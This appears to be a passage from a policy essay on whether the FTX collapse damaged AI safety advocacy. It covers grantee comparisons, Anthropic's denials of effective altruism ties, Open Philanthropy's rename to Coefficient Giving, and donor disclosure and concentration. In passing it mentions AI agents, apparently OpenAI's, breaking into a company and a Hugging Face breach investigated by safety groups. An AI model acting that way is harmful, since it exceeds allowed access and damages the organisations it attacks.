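If FTX money itself did the damage, groups that took it should have lost more access than similar groups that didn't. In one small comparison, METR and Apollo Research each had a witness at the Senate hearing on AI agents. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which had accepted FTX money, while Apollo started in 2023, after the Future Fund had closed, so it can't have had a grant. Redwood Research, a major recipient of Future Fund money, was among the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face breach, and the Center for AI Safety got its bill through a state legislature.

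Groups without FTX money were also attacked over their donors. Politico's report on the Horizon fellows was about Moskovitz's money. In September 2026 Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, attacked groups that had spread Coxon's warning for taking grants from a fund associated with Tallinn. It listed $516,000 for Encode and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project in 2025 alone. Tallinn had also led Anthropic's first large investment round, so the newsletter could present the groups as allies of the company they were warning about.

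This comparison shows no penalty for taking FTX money, but it is weak evidence. It covers only a handful of organisations, which come to mind because they succeeded. A group that lost its grant and its contacts in Congress in 2023 may have closed, and so would be missing from the comparison. The Future Fund also tried to pick promising groups, which might have done better than others even with a damaged reputation.

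Comparing grantees with other AI safety groups could also miss harm that affected both. The groups share staff, donors and conferences, so an official who distrusts the grantees may distrust the others as well. If both lost the same amount of standing, the comparison would show no difference between them. It can detect only the additional loss of standing from taking the money.

A fairer test would use the Future Fund's open call to compare AI groups that narrowly won a grant with groups that narrowly missed one, since the two should have been similar in early 2022. Researchers would need the fund's private rankings, and the call produced only 15 AI grants, several of which may have gone to people with no interest in policy. With so few grants, only a very large difference would be distinguishable from chance.

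### AI safety and pandemic prevention

Bankman-Fried's political operation focused mostly on pandemics, so if officials punished causes for their connection to him, pandemic prevention should have suffered more than AI safety.

At first glance, pandemic preparedness fared worse than AI safety after the collapse. The $30 billion package that a group founded by Sam Bankman-Fried's brother had lobbied for never passed, and in September 2023 Congress let parts of the main federal law on pandemic preparedness expire. Over the same period, AI safety gained an executive order, a summit and two institutes.

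But Congress had already refused to approve the $30 billion for pandemic preparedness when Bankman-Fried was rich and popular. By 2023 many voters and politicians were tired of Covid, and many Republicans were angry about lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Meanwhile, ChatGPT had drawn attention to AI. Political support for pandemic preparedness and AI safety would have diverged even if FTX had been an honest company.

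The difficulty is easier to see in symbols. Let T be the change in a cause's standing that would have happened without FTX, E the strength of its tie to Bankman-Fried in officials' minds, and h the harm for each unit of that tie. Then

change for pandemics − change for AI = (T for pandemics − T for AI) − h × (E for pandemics − E for AI).

The comparison can be used to estimate h only if the first bracket is close to zero, meaning that the two causes would otherwise have fared alike. That bracket is probably large and negative here, because of Covid fatigue on one side and excitement over AI on the other, and it could account for the whole gap even if h were zero. The comparison is therefore nearly useless for estimating how much harm FTX did.

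In late December 2022, less than seven weeks after the bankruptcy, Congress passed a pandemic preparedness law as part of its annual spending bill. The law created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. Senators had drafted most of it months earlier, so its passage doesn't show that they welcomed new proposals from Bankman-Fried's former allies. It is slightly better evidence that they didn't panic, because they had time to drop the law at the height of the scandal and kept it.

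## How organisations tried to keep their distance

Many people in effective altruism expected officials to hold FTX's collapse against AI safety advocates, whether or not officials did. Some stopped calling themselves effective altruists. Others changed how their organisations worked, or left advocacy to people with no ties to the movement. Anthropic is the best test of such distancing because its leaders denied belonging to the movement, although their ties to it were unusually strong and easy to look up.

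### Denying membership

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired in 2025 that the term "effective altruism" seemed slightly outdated to her, and said, "I don't identify with that terminology". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early and helps to write the principles for its model Claude, said she had met effective altruists there but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Neither quotation mentions FTX. Dario Amodei has also told interviewers that he isn't a member of the movement, and Curi and Caputo report that the company has been working to distance itself from it.

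In reply, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, a March 2025 post on the movement's forum, listed the company's ties to the movement. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell the 67th. Amodei and Paul Christiano had shared a house with Karnofsky while the two were advising Open Philanthropy. Anthropic has a trust that can, in theory, exercise significant control over the company. Its members at the time were a former managing director of GiveWell, the head of a charity that GiveWell had long funded, and Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

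The writer objected that anyone who read only the quotations would think the ties hardly existed, but did not mind that the Amodeis refused the label. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist replied that the quotations were misleading in isolation, and that the company was "vastly more EA-flavored" than almost any other large one. The employee also had some sympathy for the speakers, because a journalist can search years of public statements for the most damaging words and print them out of context.

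A denial can mislead an official even when every word of it is true. Suppose a Senate staffer is weighing a bill that both Anthropic and an EA-funded advocacy group support. If she thinks the company has no ties to the movement, she will count their support as two independent opinions. If she knows about the ties, she will give the second opinion less weight and ask whether either side stands to gain from the other's success. A reader of the forum post argued that once a policymaker learns of a financial conflict of interest, the movement has to prove that the conflict hasn't influenced its proposals, which is very hard in a technical field.

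People who deny membership usually argue that taking a grant or sharing a worry doesn't make anyone a member. Effective altruism has no membership rules, and people can hold opposite views on major questions and still do work that the movement supports. The essay *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma* blames the collapse for people's habit of calling themselves merely "EA-adjacent", but the forum discussion of it includes several reasons for avoiding the name that have little to do with public relations. One is that many effective altruists are still undecided about whether anyone should try to build very advanced AI, whereas Anthropic has already decided to build it. Another is that the label can mislead strangers, as when a liberal Episcopalian tells someone who has only ever met Mormons that she is a Christian.

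One participant recalled that even before 2020, well before FTX failed, many people in Britain who worked on the movement's causes wouldn't call themselves effective altruists. Another listed possible motives for keeping a distance, including status, future jobs and being more persuasive, but admitted it was hard to tell which was the real one. If people can't be sure of their own reasons, an outsider who hears someone deny a connection to the movement in 2025 can't safely conclude that Bankman-Fried was the cause.

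The defence works well for a student who once took a summer grant from the Future Fund, but less well for Anthropic's leaders, because a signed pledge and a shared house with the founder of GiveWell are closer ties than a shared worry. Daniela Amodei was free to reject the label, but a staffer who knew only her answer to Wired would have had a false picture of the company. She has since given a better answer, comparing herself to someone who shares parts of a political ideology but doesn't belong to the party.

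A participant from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, now identifies less with effective altruism, partly because PauseAI wants supporters who don't share all of its principles. The participant still explains the connection whenever asked. That seems the best policy for most advocates, because it lets them describe themselves as they like while still telling officials what they need to know.

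### Did denial fail Anthropic?

Eighteen months after the Wired article, a political adviser to Trump wrote the memo that placed Dario Amodei at the foundation of effective altruism. Other writers had not accepted the denials either. In February 2026, Spiked's *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* called the Amodei siblings "early EA advocates". In November, AFP reported that people consider Dario Amodei a key figure in the movement's early days, although he now distances himself from it.

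Denial didn't stop the memo's author, who was collecting material to use against Amodei and was unlikely to drop a useful charge because its target disputed it. The people most likely to believe a denial are officials with no strong opinion of the company, and they would have had no reason to say publicly that they believed it. Observers therefore see mainly the denials that failed. Anthropic may also have been thinking more about customers and future employees than about Washington.

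The denial came in a Wired article more than two years after FTX collapsed, which was perhaps too late. An earlier denial would have been even harder to believe, because the bankruptcy estate owned a large stake in Anthropic until 2024. Most of the personal ties on the forum's list also dated from before the collapse, and a statement in November 2022 would not have removed anyone's name from the pledge.

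The more serious problem was that anyone could check. Let d be what a denial gains with a listener who believes it, c what it costs with a listener who discovers the ties, and q the chance that a listener discovers them. The denial is worth making only if

(1 − q) × d > q × c, which means q < d / (d + c).

If getting caught playing down its ties would hurt a company three times as much as being believed would help it, playing them down makes sense only when the chance of discovery is below one in four. Anyone who cared could find Anthropic's ties with a short web search, so the chance was probably much higher with those people. People who had never heard of the ties were also unlikely to ask about them, so the company was mostly answering people who already knew part of the story.

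Anthropic could have avoided some ties to the movement, for example by choosing trustees from outside it, but could hardly be expected to change others, such as its president's marriage. AFP reports that Dario Amodei's personal and professional circle is closely tied to the movement. His denial of open membership can still be true, but it doesn't answer attacks about money, friends and family.

Even a perfectly convincing denial would not have ended Anthropic's trouble with the administration. In October 2025, David Sacks said that "the real issue" was the company's agenda to bring in "Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Dario Amodei answered the bias charge in a statement that month, citing a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found Anthropic's main model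 less politically biased than most of its rivals.

That was a stronger reply than refusing a label, because a sceptical official could read the study. The attacks continued anyway, first over the military contract and then over effective altruism. An opponent with several complaints can switch to another when one stops working. The memo is therefore weak evidence of how much the tie to effective altruism harmed Anthropic, since the administration might have been just as hostile to a company with Amodei's politics and no such tie.

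### A new name for the largest funder

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of EA-linked work on AI, renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, three years and a week after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The reasons it gave for the change did not include leaving a damaged reputation behind.

Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that for most of the organisation's history its staff had worked for one foundation, Good Ventures, which belongs to Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Outsiders saw the organisation and the foundation as the same thing, which was awkward now that the organisation wanted to advise other rich donors. People also confused it with better-known organisations. The word "open" in the old name fitted less well too, because the staff had once published notes from nearly every conversation with experts but couldn't keep this up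 as they grew. In an essay for Coefficient Giving (2025), the chief executive, Alexander Berger, called work with other donors a key reason for the new name.

The funding figures support this explanation. Berger wrote that donors other than Good Ventures had provided over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice as much in 2025. The organisation also discussed the idea for months and hired a naming agency, which would have been a slow response to the FTX collapse in 2022.

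Neither text mentions FTX or effective altruism, although Coefficient Giving still funds the movement's own institutions. The omission of effective altruism may have been deliberate. Tuna prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label", according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, and somebody asking billionaires for money has little to gain by mentioning a movement they may associate with a fraudster. So FTX could have made the new name more attractive, but no public evidence shows that it was the reason for the change.

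The new name did not hide the funder's past as Open Philanthropy. Berger put both names in the title of his essay, and later articles also connected them. Ten months later, Scribner called the funder "an EA-linked organization now known as Coefficient Giving", and InfluenceWatch's critical profile traces its history back through Open Philanthropy to Moskovitz and Tuna. The organisation never claimed to be hiding, so it did not fail by its own standards, but a grantee who hoped officials would forget where the money came from would have been disappointed.

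### Separation, inquiries and rules about money

Effective Ventures was the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, Giving What We Can and several other organisations in the movement. After the collapse it began to break up so that they could become independent. They had good practical reasons to want this, apart from any concern about their reputation. For instance, the shared board had made Giving What We Can pause its campaigns, even though a group that collects charity pledges had little to do with a crypto exchange.

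Legal separation protects an organisation's money better than its reputation. A creditor has to sue a particular body, but an official who distrusts effective altruists can do so without knowing which of them share a board. Legally separate bodies can also have people in common. Robinson was running the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2025 while he sat on Anthropic's trust, so anyone tracing the movement's connections could link the two without checking who owned them.

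An independent inquiry could do more for trust, because it might show who had ignored warnings and who had not known of any, which would help officials avoid blaming everyone. MacAskill and Beckstead cited such an investigation when they declined to answer TIME's questions in 2023.

Members of the movement were still asking for answers years later. In the discussion of the "EA-adjacent" essay, one person recalled asking a year earlier what the leaders had known and when, and didn't remember getting a clear answer. After Bankman-Fried's sentencing, an anonymous member complained in *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to financial crime* that a "key next step" had still not happened. If regular readers of the forum were not satisfied, a staffer with only ten minutes to look into the matter would probably not be reassured either.

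MacAskill eventually discussed FTX on podcasts, including one for a general audience, and wrote up his lessons in *Personal reflections on FTX*. This made his explanation easier to judge, but his own account can't replace a published finding by someone with no stake in his reputation.

Rules about donors have a similar weakness if the people who apply them know the donor. A check for criminal convictions would have found nothing against Bankman-Fried in early 2022. The useful information came from people who had left Alameda, but leaders who heard some of their complaints dismissed them as rumour. A better rule would require someone outside the donor's circle to interview the donor's former colleagues before an organisation accepts a very large gift, and would allow that person to take any objections to the whole board. This could prevent a similar case, but it wouldn't change the fact that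 FTX money funded work in 2022.

In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a non-profit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India that this would let them put any large return into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

Giving away their gains from Anthropic deals with the suspicion that funders support AI policy to make themselves richer, but some conflict of interest remains, because a higher share price would still mean more money for the causes they support. An official could reasonably worry that their grantees would be gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI. A reader who raised this problem on the movement's forum suggested a firewall between funders with a stake in Anthropic and the people who choose the grants. Even then, applicants might avoid criticising the company in case a funder objected.

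### New messengers

Advocates can also let other people make the argument. A senator who wouldn't meet an EA-funded lobbyist might listen to a parent, a trade unionist or an engineer who has just quit an AI company.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, had an advantage over lobbyists because he had worked on the technology he was warning about. His post drew more than 100 million views. But critics soon connected him to the movement. Within about a week, the AI researcher Goertzel argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon was a long-time "doomer" who had timed his resignation with the help of an effective altruist network. Goertzel conceded that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt, and his account of the planning is one critic's interpretation.

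The charge did not scare lawmakers away. Zvi Mowshowitz found in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that meetings became easier to get after Coxon resigned, and that the opponents' usual tactics were becoming less effective. Mowshowitz sympathises with Coxon, but the reposts by members of Congress and the invitations to advocates support his account. AI agents had recently broken into a company, and many lawmakers apparently cared more about Coxon's warning than about who his friends were.

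People with no link to the movement would be harder to attack, but few employees of AI companies can speak freely. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published interviews with current and former employees of these companies about the risks. Mowshowitz says such interviews usually feature former employees because the companies discourage current ones from talking. He sees this as evidence against the theory that the companies spread fear as marketing, since a company that wanted more of these warnings would let its staff give them.

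Coalitions offer more new messengers. Child safety groups and labour unions have their own members and their own reasons to dislike AI companies, so an official can't dismiss them by pointing to Moskovitz's money. This helped in 2025, when the alliance opposed the ban on state AI laws.

The drawback of such help is that the allies want different things. Leicht points out that an alliance this broad is good at stopping a bill but hard to redirect towards a new goal. Most of its members would never accept a deal that gave up state laws in return for stricter federal rules on the most advanced AI. An advocate who thinks that deal is worth making might therefore have to choose between her allies and the policy she cares about most. Working with them gives her some independence from effective altruism, but she then depends partly on people with other goals.

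Advocates also shouldn't use a coalition to hide who is paying. A parent who speaks to a senator for herself brings new evidence of what voters care about. If an EA-linked group pays for her trip and writes her speech without saying so, the senator again counts one opinion as two. When a reporter finds out, the parent may lose credibility she had earned without the movement's help.

### Explaining the movement openly

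The Centre for Effective Altruism could not plausibly deny its tie to the movement it is named after. Robinson instead chose to explain effective altruism in public. He told AFP in November 2026 that its ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that its members could better explain how they approach hard questions. He saw the attacks as an opportunity because "people are curious to learn about us now".

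People who admit a tie to effective altruism leave reporters nothing to expose, and they can correct exaggerated accounts of it. Robinson, for instance, can point out that global health gets more of the movement's money than AI does, which would be hard for someone who claims to know little about the movement.

Openly defending the movement also solves a problem that denying ties to it makes worse. Each respectable person who drops the movement's name may be making a sensible choice, but as more of them do so, the people who did most to damage the name become a larger share of those still using it. Suppose a stranger could find 105 well-known people under the name, and five of them, about one in twenty, were notorious. If 60 of the respectable ones dropped the name, the five would become one in nine.

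Robinson said, "We're on an up right now", and pointed to attendance at a conference in New York that October. People who attend such conferences already like the movement, or are at least curious enough to travel, so their attendance doesn't show that hostile officials have changed their minds. As head of the organisation, Robinson also has an interest in presenting the year as a recovery.

Forlini asks whether branding effective altruism an enemy of America would neutralise it or give it its biggest platform yet. She reports a Politico poll, taken after the campaign against "doomers" began, in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. This is consistent with the attacks having backfired, but people may have been reacting to Coxon or to the breach at Hugging Face, and they can think AI is dangerous without liking effective altruists.

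Nobody directs the movement, which makes the strategy harder to carry out. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who now heads Giving What We Can, told AFP that having no leader is a good thing even if it means "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Robinson also can't stop other members from telling a different story. Open defence suits some organisations much better than others. The Centre for Effective Altruism exists to support the movement, but a group that tests AI models would have to discuss Peter Singer and shrimp welfare in meetings where it could be explaining its results.

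### Disclosure and a wider range of donors

An advocate can acknowledge the tie without defending the whole movement by briefly saying who funds her. A policymaker's staffer could then decide whether an old FTX grant mattered. A public list of donors and grants, with dates and the share of the budget each provided, would answer most of the staffer's questions without anyone having to start a conversation by mentioning Bankman-Fried.

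Disclosure would also help with current funding. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Coefficient Giving's main donors have a stake in one of OpenAI's rivals. This doesn't mean the investigators got anything wrong, but a senator reading their findings would want to know about that stake and should hear about it from them first.

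The organisations should disclose money and formal positions, but they don't need to publish details of everyone's private life. After the Wired interview, a commenter on the forum quoted the website for Daniela Amodei's 2017 wedding, on which the couple said they were excited about effective altruism. Others thought this was unfair. A recruiter for the movement said that several candidates had declined leadership jobs because they didn't want people on the forum to criticise their personal lives. A marriage matters when it creates a conflict of interest, such as when a funder is married to the head of a company that could benefit from the grants. An official usually learns much less from knowing who someone used to live with.

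Even good disclosure can't make funding from one donor look broadly based. Leicht warns that political money which flows "too narrowly and visibly" will strengthen opponents and raise suspicion. He is writing about employees of AI companies rather than FTX. These employees could soon become very rich as their employers go public. Only a few advocacy groups are ready to spend these employees' money in Washington, and those groups largely share a strategy. He would prefer a wider choice of groups that could work with both parties and with politicians who disagree about the rest of technology policy.

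His warning points to a tension between the two remedies, disclosing donors and finding more of them. A group that gets nearly all its money from one person gives its opponents an easy target by disclosing this, but hiding it will make the story worse when somebody finds out. Having more donors removes the target, but finding them takes years, which doesn't help a group that has to answer a staffer's questions about its funding next week.

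Coefficient Giving has made some progress towards a wider base. Moskovitz and Tuna gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025, and other donors committed over $200 million that year, so outside money came to very roughly a quarter of the total. One common way to measure concentration is

effective number of donors = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + ... + sₙ²),

where each s is one donor's share of the money. If the couple count as one donor with three quarters, and a dozen others split the rest equally, the answer is only about 1.8. The money behind those thirteen names would be slightly more concentrated than if two donors had each given half.

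AI safety groups are probably in a worse position. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given over $300 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendations, mostly for global health. That money does little to help an AI group that depends on Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's new website lists only the donors to each fund who agree to be named, so officials can't use it to identify everyone who pays for AI work.

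The next wave of money may not make the field more independent either. Stan puts it at $40 billion a year and writes that it depends on share sales at two AI companies. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. If 100 newly rich employees each gave the same amount to AI safety, the result of the formula would be 100 donors. A staffer worried about Anthropic's influence should count them as closer to one, because their money would all have come from the same company and they might still own its shares.

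So the remedy depends partly on finding donors whose wealth comes from somewhere else and who disagree with each other about AI policy. Having such donors would also have limited the damage in 2022. A group that got 5% of its budget from the Future Fund could lose the grant, say so publicly and carry on, while a group that got 80% might have had to close even if its friends in Congress still trusted it.
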